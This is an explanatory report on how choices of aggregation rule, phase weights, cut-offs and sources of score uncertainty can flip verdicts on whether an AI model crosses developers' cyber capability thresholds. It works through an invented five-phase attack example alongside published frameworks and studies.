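# How aggregation rules and score uncertainty change verdicts on AI cyber capability thresholds

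## What a verdict on cyber capability rests on

Companies that build the most capable AI models test new ones for their skill at cyberattacks and use the results to help decide on safeguards. Many of these companies have published a safety framework, which describes abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need extra protection. Each description is a capability threshold. The threshold for cyberattacks is usually a sentence or two long and might describe, for example, a model that can carry out a whole attack on a well-defended network without human help. Once a company concludes that a model has reached the threshold, it must apply the safeguards its framework requires at that level.

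A verdict is a statement that a model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that this is still undetermined. Reaching a verdict from tests requires someone to decide which parts of an attack to test, how to combine the results, and how good the combined result must be. Two careful teams can decide these things differently and reach opposite verdicts from identical test results. The results are also uncertain, because a model that succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts today might succeed in 10 or 14 tomorrow, and a poor test set-up can hide what the model can do.

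### From attempts to a verdict

An attacker who breaks into an organisation's network works through a sequence of steps called a kill chain. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry association, recommends in its technical report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that developers write out this chain when they plan their tests, and refers them to standard catalogues such as the Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE ATT&CK. Five phases are enough to show how evaluators reach a verdict. Suppose they give a model 20 attempts at each phase, and start each attempt from the position an attacker would hold by that stage.

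| Phase | What the attacker does | Successes in 20 attempts | Phase score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learns what computers, software and people the target has | 18 | 0.90 |
| Initial access | Gets a first foothold, on one machine or one account | 15 | 0.75 |
| Privilege escalation | Turns an ordinary user's rights into an administrator's | 12 | 0.60 |
| Lateral movement | Spreads from the first machine to others on the network | 9 | 0.45 |
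| Final objective | Does what the attack was for, such as copying data or stopping a service | 14 | 0.70 |

The model and its scores are invented and serve as the running example. A phase score is the share of attempts at one phase that the model completes. A phase profile is a table like this one that keeps the scores separate and also gives each score's uncertainty and the test conditions.

Evaluators turn the five phase scores into a yes-or-no verdict by applying an aggregation rule, a formula or logical condition that combines the scores into one result. If they take the plain average, the composite score is 0.68. This is above the cut-off of 0.60 used in the running example, so they declare the threshold crossed. A result exactly on the cut-off also counts as a crossing here. This convention can matter because the privilege escalation score is exactly 0.60. An evaluator who checks the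 phases one at a time would pass it under "at least 0.60" and fail it under "more than 0.60".

Evaluators can also have the model attempt a whole attack instead of testing each phase separately. The full-chain completion rate is the share of runs in which the model completes every required step, so it needs no aggregation rule. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use results from a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network as the best public proxy for the ability described in the developers' thresholds, though they caution that these results don't directly estimate success in real crime. A limitation of the full-chain rate is that it is zero for any model that never finishes, whether the model fails at the second step or the thirty-second.

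### The thresholds as the developers wrote them

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a framework and have revised it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but the April 2025 version was still in use on 27 October, when Help Net Security published *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April 2026, covers Google DeepMind's models and has one cyber threshold.

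Anthropic dropped destructive cyber operations as a category in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. Until then, the policy had described them as a possible source of serious risk but left both the exact threshold and the safeguards for later. The Frontier Model Forum published its comparison of members' thresholds 11 days before the change, so Anthropic's old wording still appears there. Later revisions have not brought back a cyber threshold. The entries up to May in Anthropic's public change log (Anthropic, 2026) concern other matters. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, has thresholds for two levels of chemical and biological weapons production, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and for automated research.

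| Framework | What the model must be able to do | What reaching the threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice | No deployment until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk |
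| OpenAI, Critical | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them, with tools but no human help; or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish, given only a general goal | Safeguards during development as well, whatever the plans for release |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Provide "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | Stronger protection against theft of the model; before external release, safeguards and a reviewed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |
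| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No cyber threshold | Nothing under this policy |

Anterola and colleagues observe that Anthropic, whose row is empty, still tests for cyber capability, but without a policy commitment that would tie safeguards to the result. In practice, the company does restrict what most customers can do with its models in this field. Levels also appear in documents outside the three frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section of risk tiers for cyber offence, and Anthropic covers statutory thresholds, such as those in California's SB 53, in separate compliance frameworks.

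OpenAI can release a model that it has rated Critical. It gave that rating to GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for operating desktop software, and released it to all paying ChatGPT users with the protections it had built for an earlier Critical model. Nine days later it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, but released it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The rating is more restrictive during development, when OpenAI's rules call for a halt to further work until the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. An uncertain verdict can also restrict work. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for its model Astra and was pausing internal work on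 the model that lacked stricter security controls. It settled on Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

Under Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment, because it is presumed to lack the abilities needed to contribute much to severe harm. If a verdict of "not crossed" is mistaken, the framework does not require the safeguards that the model's real abilities call for. A mistaken "crossed" uses up the developer's time and money and may keep a useful tool from people who defend networks.

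Other checks can catch some of these mistakes. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. By November 2026 the company also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to the public, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

### Where the number comes from

None of the cyber thresholds in the table contains a number that an evaluator could compare with a test score. The frameworks use words such as "many", "sufficient" and "hardened" instead. Developers can include numbers in their thresholds, as Anthropic does for automated AI research. It considers that threshold met if, among other conditions, AI capabilities advance at double the expected rate, or if its models could replace its whole research staff at no more than about five times the cost.

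"Can" may be the hardest word in a capability threshold to turn into a number. A threshold describes something a model can do, whereas a test measures how often the model did it. Suppose a model builds a working exploit in one attempt out of 50. That success rate is enough for an attacker who can retry easily and unnoticed, but close to useless for one whom defenders will catch after a single failure. Any cut-off, whether 0.60 or another value, depends on an assumption about which of these attackers matters, and evaluators have to supply that assumption themselves.

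*New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (Axios, 2025) reports OpenAI's figures for a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the contestant breaks into practice systems to retrieve hidden pieces of text. GPT-5 scored 27%, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. The jump is large and the caution looks sensible, but a percentage on such an exercise does not by itself show that a model removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations".

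The wording of the thresholds gives slightly more guidance on the aggregation rule. Both OpenAI thresholds join two routes with "or", so a model needs to satisfy only one route to meet a threshold. The end-to-end attack route requires success in every phase the attack depends on, which suggests a rule under which one weak phase lowers the overall result. The other route, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, has its own tests. The five phase scores in the running example apply only to the end-to-end route, so an evaluator who found them too low could not report from those scores alone that the model falls short of High.

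Google's wording gives no comparable hint because it concerns harm, not steps. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could reach OpenAI's High without reaching Google's threshold, because OpenAI's depends on what a model can do and Google's on how much harm it would add compared with a world without generative AI. They propose translating both into expected annual harm, calculated for each type of attack as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm per success. Phase scores would enter the calculation through P. The proposal usefully makes the assumptions visible, but it still requires judgement. Anterola and colleagues describe all their parameter values as illustrative choices of their own, to be replaced when better data arrive.

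Developers acknowledge that they leave much to judgement. Google warns that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give specific details in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum lists the total amount of evidence needed for such a finding as an open question, and notes that developers must still decide for themselves what counts as "significant" help to an attacker. This restraint is reasonable because cyber tests go out of date quickly, and a number fixed in 2025 might have been meaningless by 2026. But it also means that outsiders cannot work out the verdict from the framework and test results unless they learn which rule and cut-off the evaluators used.

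### Three causes of a flip

A flip is a change of verdict that occurs when one choice or one uncertain quantity changes and everything else stays the same. Changing the aggregation rule can cause a flip even with the same data. In the running example, an evaluator who averages the scores would get 0.68 and conclude that the model has crossed the threshold. An evaluator who thinks an attack is only as good as its weakest phase would take the lowest score, 0.45 for lateral movement, and conclude that it has not. Both would be calculating correctly but disagreeing about what the threshold means.

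Sampling error is the chance variation that comes from making a limited number of attempts. Under the lowest-score rule, the break-even value, or smallest change that reverses the verdict, is three more successes at lateral movement, which would have raised that phase to 12 out of 20 and the composite score to 0.60. Chance could easily explain a gap of that size, since a model with a true success rate of 0.60 would get nine or fewer successes in about one in eight series of 20 attempts. The average is less sensitive to sampling error on these scores, because it would fall below the cut-off only with nine fewer successes, spread over the five phases in any way.

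Under-elicitation is a test result below what the model could do with better tools, prompts, budget or access. Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 5.5 show how much test conditions can matter. At each of three access levels, the model made five attempts at each of ten multistage cyber challenges. With the safeguards for ordinary customers, it completed none of the 50 trials, because the safeguards blocked every one at the first prompt. It completed four with the safeguards for approved defenders and 34 with those for approved attack-testing teams, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic varied the safeguards to compare levels of access, and nobody proposed the lowest figure as a measure of the model's ability. But the underlying model was the same throughout, and an evaluator who saw only the results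 with defender access would have put its score at 0.08 instead of 0.68.

Less visible shortfalls occur in ordinary capability testing. In 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before answering, or taking several answers and keeping the best. It judged the risk of substantially underestimating capability to be low.

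The three missing successes at lateral movement might be due to bad luck or a clumsy tool, and the score would be 0.45 either way. Running 200 attempts instead of 20 would shrink the sampling error, but if the tool is the problem, it would only measure more precisely how well the model does with that tool. A better tool would address under-elicitation, but a score from 20 attempts would still depend partly on luck. Neither change would settle whether to use the average or the lowest score. Luck can push a score up or down, while under-elicitation can only push it down. Correcting for under-elicitation can therefore change a verdict from "not crossed" to "crossed", but never the reverse, provided that raising a phase score never lowers the overall result.

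### How often real verdicts flip

An initial search of the literature found no study that measures how often real cyber verdicts flip, though one may exist. Such a study would be difficult because researchers would need the attempts and successes in each phase, the test conditions, the rule, the cut-off and the verdict for many models. Anterola and colleagues note that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it difficult for outsiders to check even a single verdict.

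Even with complete data, the share of verdicts that flip would depend on which alternatives the researcher accepts as reasonable. Someone who compares only the average and a slightly reweighted average will find few flips, while someone who also includes the lowest and highest scores will find many. A flip rate calculated from the running example or from published scores therefore reflects the researcher's assumptions and is not a frequency observed among real verdicts. A calculation can still show the smallest change that would reverse a given verdict.

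## Comparing the minimum, the mean and other rules on the same scores

The average and the lowest score give opposite verdicts on the running example because they differ in how far a strong phase can make up for a weak one. Researchers who build composite scores call this compensability. It ranges from complete, where one excellent phase outweighs any number of failures, to none, where a single weak phase decides the result.

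### Five rules and what they assume

The minimum is the lowest phase score. An evaluator who uses it assumes that strength in one phase cannot make up for weakness in another. Requiring a minimum of at least 0.60 is the same as requiring every phase to reach 0.60.

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number. *Step 6* (Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna, 2019), a set of training slides for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes this rule as "perfect (and constant) substitutability". In the running example, one extra success in 20 attempts at any phase raises the mean by 0.01, however good the model already is at that phase.

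The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five phase scores. Strong phases still make up for weak ones, but less effectively as the gap between them widens. One extra success at lateral movement, the weakest phase, raises the geometric mean by about 0.014, while one at reconnaissance, the strongest, raises it by 0.007.

The product multiplies the same scores but does not take the root. It ranks models in the same order as the geometric mean but on a different scale. If success in one phase does not affect the chance of success in the next, the product is also the probability of completing all the phases in a row.

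An evaluator who uses the maximum, the highest phase score, assumes that meeting any one condition is enough to reach the threshold. This makes little sense for the phases of a single attack, since a model that can only do reconnaissance can't complete the attack. The maximum suits scores for alternative routes to the same threshold, such as the two that OpenAI joins with "or". An evaluator could take the minimum across the phases of the end-to-end route, and then the maximum of that result and the score for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

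Test designers in education face the same choice. *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems* (McBee, Peters and Waterman, 2014) compares "and" (minimum), "or" (maximum) and "mean" rules for selecting gifted pupils. It examines how the rule affects the number of pupils selected and how much their abilities vary.

| Rule | Composite score | Cut-off | Verdict | Fewest successes at lateral movement, out of 20, that would still cross |
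|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.60 | Crossed | 0 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.68 | 0.60 | Crossed | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 0.66 | 0.60 | Crossed | 6 |
| Product | 0.128 | 0.078 | Crossed | 6 |
| Minimum | 0.45 | 0.60 | Not crossed | 12 |

In the last column, the lateral movement score changes and the other four phases' scores stay the same. Under the arithmetic mean, the evaluator would declare the threshold crossed even if the model failed at lateral movement in 19 of 20 attempts.

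Four of these rules belong to one family, the generalized means. For n scores s₁ to sₙ and an exponent p, the composite score is

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Setting the exponent p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and letting p approach 0 gives the geometric mean. Setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean, in which weak scores have even more influence. The result approaches the minimum as p goes to negative infinity and the maximum as p goes to infinity. An evaluator can lower p gradually to see where the verdict changes. In the running example, it changes at about p = −3.5, so only rules close to the minimum reverse the verdict. The harmonic mean is 0.64, which still crosses the threshold.

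Rules in this family can differ much more when one score is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applied them to published scores for GPT-5 in ten areas of cognitive ability. The arithmetic mean was 58%, the geometric mean 16% and the harmonic mean 0%. GPT-5 had scored zero for storing long-term memories, which would have made the geometric mean zero if Fourati had not replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. A replacement 10,000 times larger, still no more than 1%, would have raised the geometric mean to about 40%.

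Cyber evaluators can run into the same problem, because a model may well fail all 20 attempts at a hard phase. If the model in the running example never succeeded at lateral movement, its geometric mean would be 0, but a single success would raise it to 0.43. An evaluator who plans to use the geometric mean needs to decide how to treat zeros before seeing the scores.

Fourati proposes averaging the composite score over all exponents from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24%. He considers the minimum impractical because it changes only when the weakest score improves. A developer who tracked the minimum over several models could see no change while the score for every other phase rose from 0.60 to 0.90. But an evaluator who averages over rules still has to choose which ones to include. In the running example, every exponent from −1 to 1 gives "crossed", so this range excludes the rules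 that would give the opposite verdict.

### Making the cut-offs comparable

Multiplying numbers below 1 makes them smaller, so a product of phase scores shouldn't be judged against the same 0.60 cut-off. The running example's product is 0.128, far below 0.60, but even a model that scored 0.90 in all five phases would be rated "not crossed", with a product of 0.59.

An evaluator can find a comparable cut-off for each rule by applying the rule to a hypothetical model that scores exactly 0.60 in every phase. The two means, the minimum and the maximum all return 0.60. The product returns 0.60⁵, or 0.078, and the running example's 0.128 is well above that. The cut-off for a product also depends on the number of phases. It would be 0.130 with four phases and 0.028 with seven. An evaluator who splits one phase into two but keeps the old cut-off unintentionally makes the threshold harder to cross.

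This method treats 0.60 as equally demanding in every phase, but the lateral movement tests might be harder than the others. Suppose that human experts succeed in half of their attempts at lateral movement and in all of their attempts at the other phases. An evaluator might then divide each of the model's scores by the experts' score for the same phase. The lateral movement score would rise from 0.45 to 0.90, and the lowest score would become the 0.60 for privilege escalation. The verdict under the minimum would change to "crossed", even though the model's behaviour had not changed.

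Tofallis, in *Add or Multiply?*, warns that when scores are added, the choice of common scale can change the ranking markedly. He recommends multiplying them instead, which avoids the problem. For example, dividing every model's lateral movement score by 0.50 doubles every product, so the order stays the same. But rescaling can still change a verdict if the cut-off is fixed. The same adjustment would raise a geometric mean of 0.55 to 0.63, above a cut-off of 0.60. Evaluators who rescale the scores therefore have to reconsider the cut-off as well, whichever rule they use.

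### When the minimum and the mean disagree

The minimum of a set of scores is never higher than their geometric mean, which is never higher than their arithmetic mean. If all three rules use the same cut-off, scores that meet it under the minimum therefore also meet it under both means, and scores that meet it under the geometric mean also meet it under the arithmetic mean. The minimum and the arithmetic mean give different verdicts when at least one phase scores below the cut-off but the arithmetic mean is at or above it.

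The average reaches the cut-off when the strong phases exceed it by at least as much in total as the weak phases fall short. In the running example, reconnaissance, initial access and the final objective exceed the cut-off of 0.60 by 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, a total of 0.55. This is more than three times the only shortfall, 0.15 at lateral movement, so the average reaches the cut-off.

How often this happens depends on the models being tested. In a simple hypothetical population, each model's five phase scores are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each phase then has a 40% chance of reaching 0.60, and the chance that all five reach it is 0.40⁵, or 1.0%.

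For the arithmetic mean to reach 0.60, the scores must add up to at least 3. By symmetry, this is as likely as a total of 2 or less. The probability of such a total is

(2⁵ − 5 × 1⁵) / 5! = 27/120 = 22.5%

The term 2⁵/5! would be the probability if scores could exceed 1. The subtraction removes the cases in which one of the five scores does. Any profile that passes under the minimum also passes under the mean, so the two rules disagree on 21.5% of profiles, the difference between their pass rates.

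Other invented populations give very different answers.

| Invented population of five-phase profiles | Mean crosses 0.60 | Minimum crosses 0.60 | Verdicts disagree (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scores, spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 22.5% | 1.0% | 21.5% |
| Independent scores, spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 | 99.2% | 32.8% | 66.4% |
| Independent scores, spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
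| One score from 0 to 1, the same in all five phases | 40% | 40% | 0% |

A flip rate therefore depends on the population of profiles as well as the pair of rules. The choice of rule hardly ever changes the verdict for models that are weak at everything, and never does for models that are equally good at everything. It changes the verdict most often for models that are good on average but uneven. Readers can't interpret a claim that switching from the mean to the minimum changes a fifth of verdicts unless they know which models it covers.

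Part of the 21.5% arises because the minimum is a stricter test at the same cut-off. If an evaluator lowered its cut-off to 0.26, the minimum would pass 22.5% of the evenly spread population, the same share as the mean. The two rules would still disagree on 17.3% of profiles, with some passing only under the mean and others now passing only under the minimum. The running example would cross under both. But equal pass rates are a weak reason for choosing a cut-off, because it would be hard to argue from the wording of any threshold that success in a quarter of attempts at the worst phase is enough.

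Onishi (2018) simulated both kinds of rule on the actual results of 251 doctors who sat Japan's national certification exam in family medicine between 2015 and 2017. The exam had four parts: two assessments of clinical skills, a multiple-choice test and a portfolio of cases. If candidates had to pass every part, 47 (18.73%) would have failed. If a weighted mean let strong parts make up for weak ones, 12 (4.78%) would have failed. The choice of rule therefore changed the outcome for at least 35 candidates, or 14% of the total. The study relied on simulation because the examining body doesn't publish its cut-offs in detail.

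The doctors' results also show how much the correlation between scores matters. The failure rates for the four parts ranged from 4.38% to 7.57%. About 23% of candidates would have failed at least one part if failures had been independent, and 7.57% if they had overlapped as much as possible. The actual figure, 18.73%, is much closer to the result for independence, although the correlations between the parts were positive, from 0.10 to 0.62. If phase scores in cyber tests are as loosely related, the choice between the minimum and the mean will often matter for models near the cut-off. It will matter much less if general ability drives all the scores.

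Rules can also give widely different numbers without changing the verdict. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that newer ones have long since replaced. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at avoiding detection and attribution, 30% at malware development, 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. The maximum is more than six times the minimum, and the arithmetic mean is 22%, but all three are far below the 0.60 cut-off. Google DeepMind did not use such a cut-off, but its researchers judged that the model lacked the skills to give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and none of these rules produces a score that contradicts that judgment.

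### When a person supplies the weak phase

The case for using the minimum is convincing when an attack requires every phase and the model works alone. An attacker who cannot get beyond the first machine will not reach data on the others, however good the reconnaissance was.

Even there, the minimum discards information. A model that scored 0.45 in all five phases would have the same minimum as the running example, but if the phases are independent, the running example would complete the whole attack about seven times as often. The minimum identifies the phase that limits the model most, but it does not show how much difficulty the other phases add.

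A more serious objection is that the model may not work alone. A criminal who is good at lateral movement needs no help with it and can use the model for the rest. The simplest way to represent this case is to leave lateral movement out of the running example. The minimum of the remaining four scores is 0.60, exactly the cut-off, so the verdict changes to "crossed". One fewer success at privilege escalation would change it back.

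The same method works for a person with some skill in every phase. The evaluator takes the higher of the model's score and the person's score for each phase, then takes the minimum of the five results. The attacker and the model in this table are both invented.

| Phase | Model alone | Attacker alone | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Initial access | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
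| Privilege escalation | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Lateral movement | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Final objective | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Minimum | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

Neither the person nor the model reaches 0.60 alone, but together they do. The calculation overstates the pair's score because it assumes that the person can take over where the model stopped without losing anything. It still shows why a low minimum for the model is poor evidence that the model adds little danger. The model is good at initial access, which is what matters to this attacker.

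The bottleneck framework from Rodriguez and colleagues supports both sides. They define a bottleneck as a stage of an attack that presents significant hurdles for the attacker. To find bottlenecks, they studied records of real breaches from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in past attacks. They then chose 50 practice challenges to test the skills that matter at those bottlenecks. This approach, like the case for the minimum, assumes that some stages hold back the whole attack.

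But they looked for the bottlenecks that human attackers face. In their view, the main risk is that AI will make it much easier to carry out a phase that has so far taken a lot of time, money or expertise. A model that could do only that phase would have a minimum score close to zero, yet it would give attackers what they lacked. On this view, evaluators should pay most attention to the phases that people find hardest, whether or not the model also does poorly on them.

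There is evidence that attackers divide the work in this way. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and their examples span the phases of an attack. People asked for help with researching a target organisation, writing more persuasive fraudulent messages or picking out sensitive documents from a large collection. These are single tasks within a larger operation, which suggests that people did much of the rest. But the catalogue dates from before March 2025, when models could do less on their own, so it is a poor guide to how common this division of labour is now.

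Whether an evaluator should allow for human help depends on the threshold. A person taking over halfway would defeat the purpose of testing the end-to-end routes to OpenAI's two thresholds, so the evaluator should still count the phase that person would handle. Google's threshold concerns uplift, the help a model gives people, so a model's weakness at something its users can already do should count for little.

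Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish help that lets more people launch sophisticated attacks from help that makes attacks faster and more numerous. A skilled person can do the lateral movement for the model in one network, but not in a thousand at once. So when a threshold is about the number of attacks, the weak phase may still limit how many are possible, even though it wouldn't prevent any single attack.

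Some attacks do not need every phase. For example, an attack aimed at the first machine it reaches involves no lateral movement. An evaluator who plans to leave out a phase should say so before testing, because anyone who has seen the results can raise the minimum by removing the lowest score. In the running example, dropping one phase is enough to change the verdict.

### When a low score means more danger

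The minimum is a strict rule for declaring a capability threshold crossed because higher phase scores mean greater capability. If lower scores meant greater capability, the minimum would be a lenient rule.

*Graph of Effort* (Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß, 2025) proposes a method of this kind for security teams that must decide which software flaws to deal with first. It divides an attack into reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the malicious material), delivery and exploitation, and rates the effort an attacker would need to use AI at each step from 0 to 3. The effort is 0 if suitable tools already exist, 1 if the attacker would have to train a model but could find the data, 2 if the attacker would have to generate the data automatically, and 3 if even that is impossible. The flaw's score is the minimum across the steps.

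Their reason is that if AI makes one step easy, the flaw as a whole becomes more exposed. Taking the lowest effort is like taking the highest capability score, because effort is lowest at the step where AI helps most. The two rules match exactly if an evaluator defines effort in the running example as 1 minus the phase score. The lowest effort is then 0.10, at reconnaissance, which has the highest phase score, 0.90.

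One of their worked examples is a flaw in a service-desk program. They gave reconnaissance an effort score of 2 and both weaponization and delivery a 0, and skipped exploitation because it needed no further action. The minimum is 0, which marks the flaw as easy to exploit with AI. The plain mean of the three scores is 0.67. An analyst who believed an attack is only as easy as its hardest step would use the maximum, 2, and might give the flaw a lower priority.

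Mehra and colleagues intend a worst-case analysis, and for defenders sorting a list of flaws, too much caution may lead only to some wasted work. They allow analysts to use a weighted average instead, and say their design choices still need testing against real attacks. They also suggest entering a skipped step as infinity. A minimum ignores that value, but any average would become infinite, so an analyst who switches to an average also has to change how the method handles skipped steps.

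*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger comparison, with scores for 18 models on 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks. The items cover the four main risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, including cyber offence. The Code sets out how developers can meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. Higher scores mean that a model responds more safely to harmful requests. The scores do not measure how well it could carry out an attack.

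Emmerson and colleagues gave a model each item in several forms. Four kinds of alteration changed the wording, tone or framing, or asked the model to reconsider its answer. A further version placed the request in a realistic work setting with documents and a conversation history. Their dashboard can show either an average over all the altered versions or a worst case, which takes the model's lowest score on any version of each item and averages those scores over the items. The worst case therefore takes the minimum over different forms of one request, not over the phases of an attack.

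Every model scored lower under the worst case, by between 14 and 37 points out of 100.

| Model | Average | Worst case | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.85 | 73.09 | −14.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.70 | 65.35 | −18.35 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 83.52 | 65.94 | −17.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.42 | 35.83 | −36.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.35 | 50.28 | −22.07 |

The models' ranking also changed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher than GPT-oss-120b on average but slightly lower in the worst case. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B were almost level on average but 14 points apart in the worst case. On many items, Llama responded badly to at least one version, which its average did not show.

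Emmerson and colleagues report scores and letter grades, not verdicts, so counting flips requires choosing a cut-off. At 60 points, 16 of the 18 models would pass on the average but only seven in the worst case, so nine verdicts would flip. At 70 points, 11 would flip, and at 90 none would, because no model reaches 90 under either rule. These counts are illustrative and do not describe decisions anyone made.

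Some of the fall would occur even if all versions of an item were equally hard, because the lowest of several uncertain results tends to be below their average. Suppose that scoring were pass or fail, and that Claude Sonnet 5's successes on the five versions of an item were independent, with the same success rates for every item. Its worst-case score would then be about 47. If its responses to all versions of an item were always equally safe, the worst case would equal the average of 88. The actual worst-case score of 73 is between the two, which suggests that its lapses tend to occur on the same items.

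## Choosing phase weights and testing them

The plain average counts every phase equally. An evaluator who thinks some phases matter more can use a weighted mean. The evaluator gives each phase a weight, makes the weights add up to 1, and calculates

W = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where s₁ to sₙ are the phase scores and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. With 0.40 on lateral movement and 0.15 on each of the other four phases, the running example scores 0.62. It still crosses the cut-off of 0.60, but only just.

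### What a weight can stand for

Weights can represent each phase's share of the money and working time an attack takes. Suppose lateral movement takes 30% of the total, and a model does half of that work. The attacker then saves 15% of the total. Adding up the savings for all phases gives a weighted mean, so the weights have a clear meaning if the phase scores measure savings. Success rates are only a rough substitute for savings. A tool that works in 45% of attempts might save most of the money and time if failures use up neither and are easy to spot, but very little if the first failure alerts the defenders.

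A phase can cost little and still require a scarce skill. If a phase takes a specialist one afternoon, a group that has the specialist can complete it easily, but a group without one may be unable to complete it. If a threshold concerns the help a model gives to people who could not otherwise attack, scarcity of skill is probably a better basis for weights than cost.

Harm is harder to divide among the phases of a single attack. If the attack needs all five phases, stopping any one of them prevents all the harm, so no phase has a natural share of it. Harm weights make more sense when an attacker can do damage along the way, for example by stealing files from the first machine and then from each machine they reach later.

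Evaluators who can't measure any of these may ask experts how important each phase is. They need to tell the experts what "important" means, because if one expert thinks of cost and another of harm, the average of their answers has no clear meaning.

It is easier to count how often attackers use AI in each phase, and Rodriguez and colleagues list frequency-based weights for individual attack techniques as part of their benchmark. But common uses aren't necessarily the dangerous ones. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 used AI for preparatory work such as writing malware, and only 54 used it for lateral movement. Weights based on these counts would make preparatory work about ten times as important as lateral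 movement. Yet Anthropic also found that using AI in the later stages of an attack is often a sign of a higher-risk actor, so an evaluator concerned with harm could use the same study to justify a large weight on lateral movement.

Counts of past use also depend on what past models could do. If attackers rarely used AI for lateral movement because earlier models were bad at it, that phase would get a low weight even as newer models became good at it.

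### Equal weights are also a choice

Equal weights give more influence to any part of the attack that the evaluator divides into more phases. Suppose the evaluator split lateral movement into four steps and the model scored 0.45 on each. The plain average across the resulting eight phases would be 0.59, below the cut-off. This would reverse the verdict even though the evaluator never decided that lateral movement mattered more. Splitting reconnaissance in two, with 0.90 on each half, would instead raise the average from 0.68 to 0.72.

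An evaluation that omits an attack phase gives it a weight of zero, even if it averages the remaining phases equally. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025), in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, found that existing evaluations often overlooked evasion, where attackers hide their presence, and persistence, where they keep long-term access to a system. They think AI could be particularly effective at both, so leaving them out is a large decision about weights.

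### The weight that reverses the verdict

The break-even weight is the point at which the composite score equals the cut-off. Let w be the weight on lateral movement, and let the other four phases, which average 0.7375, share the rest equally. The composite score is

0.7375 × (1 − w) + 0.45 × w = 0.7375 − 0.2875w

This equals 0.60 when w is 0.478, so the verdict flips once lateral movement has more than about 48% of the weight. At that weight, lateral movement counts 3.7 times as much as each of the other phases. An evaluator might defend this for an attack whose only difficulty is spreading through a network, but would need to give a specific argument.

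Putting more weight on any other phase cannot flip the verdict in this way, because the others all score at least 0.60. Reducing the weight on one of them cannot flip it either. Even if the evaluator dropped reconnaissance, the strongest phase, and split its weight equally among the remaining phases, the score would be 0.625. A weighted mean always lies between the lowest and highest phase scores, so no set of weights can change the verdict if every phase is on the same side of the cut-off.

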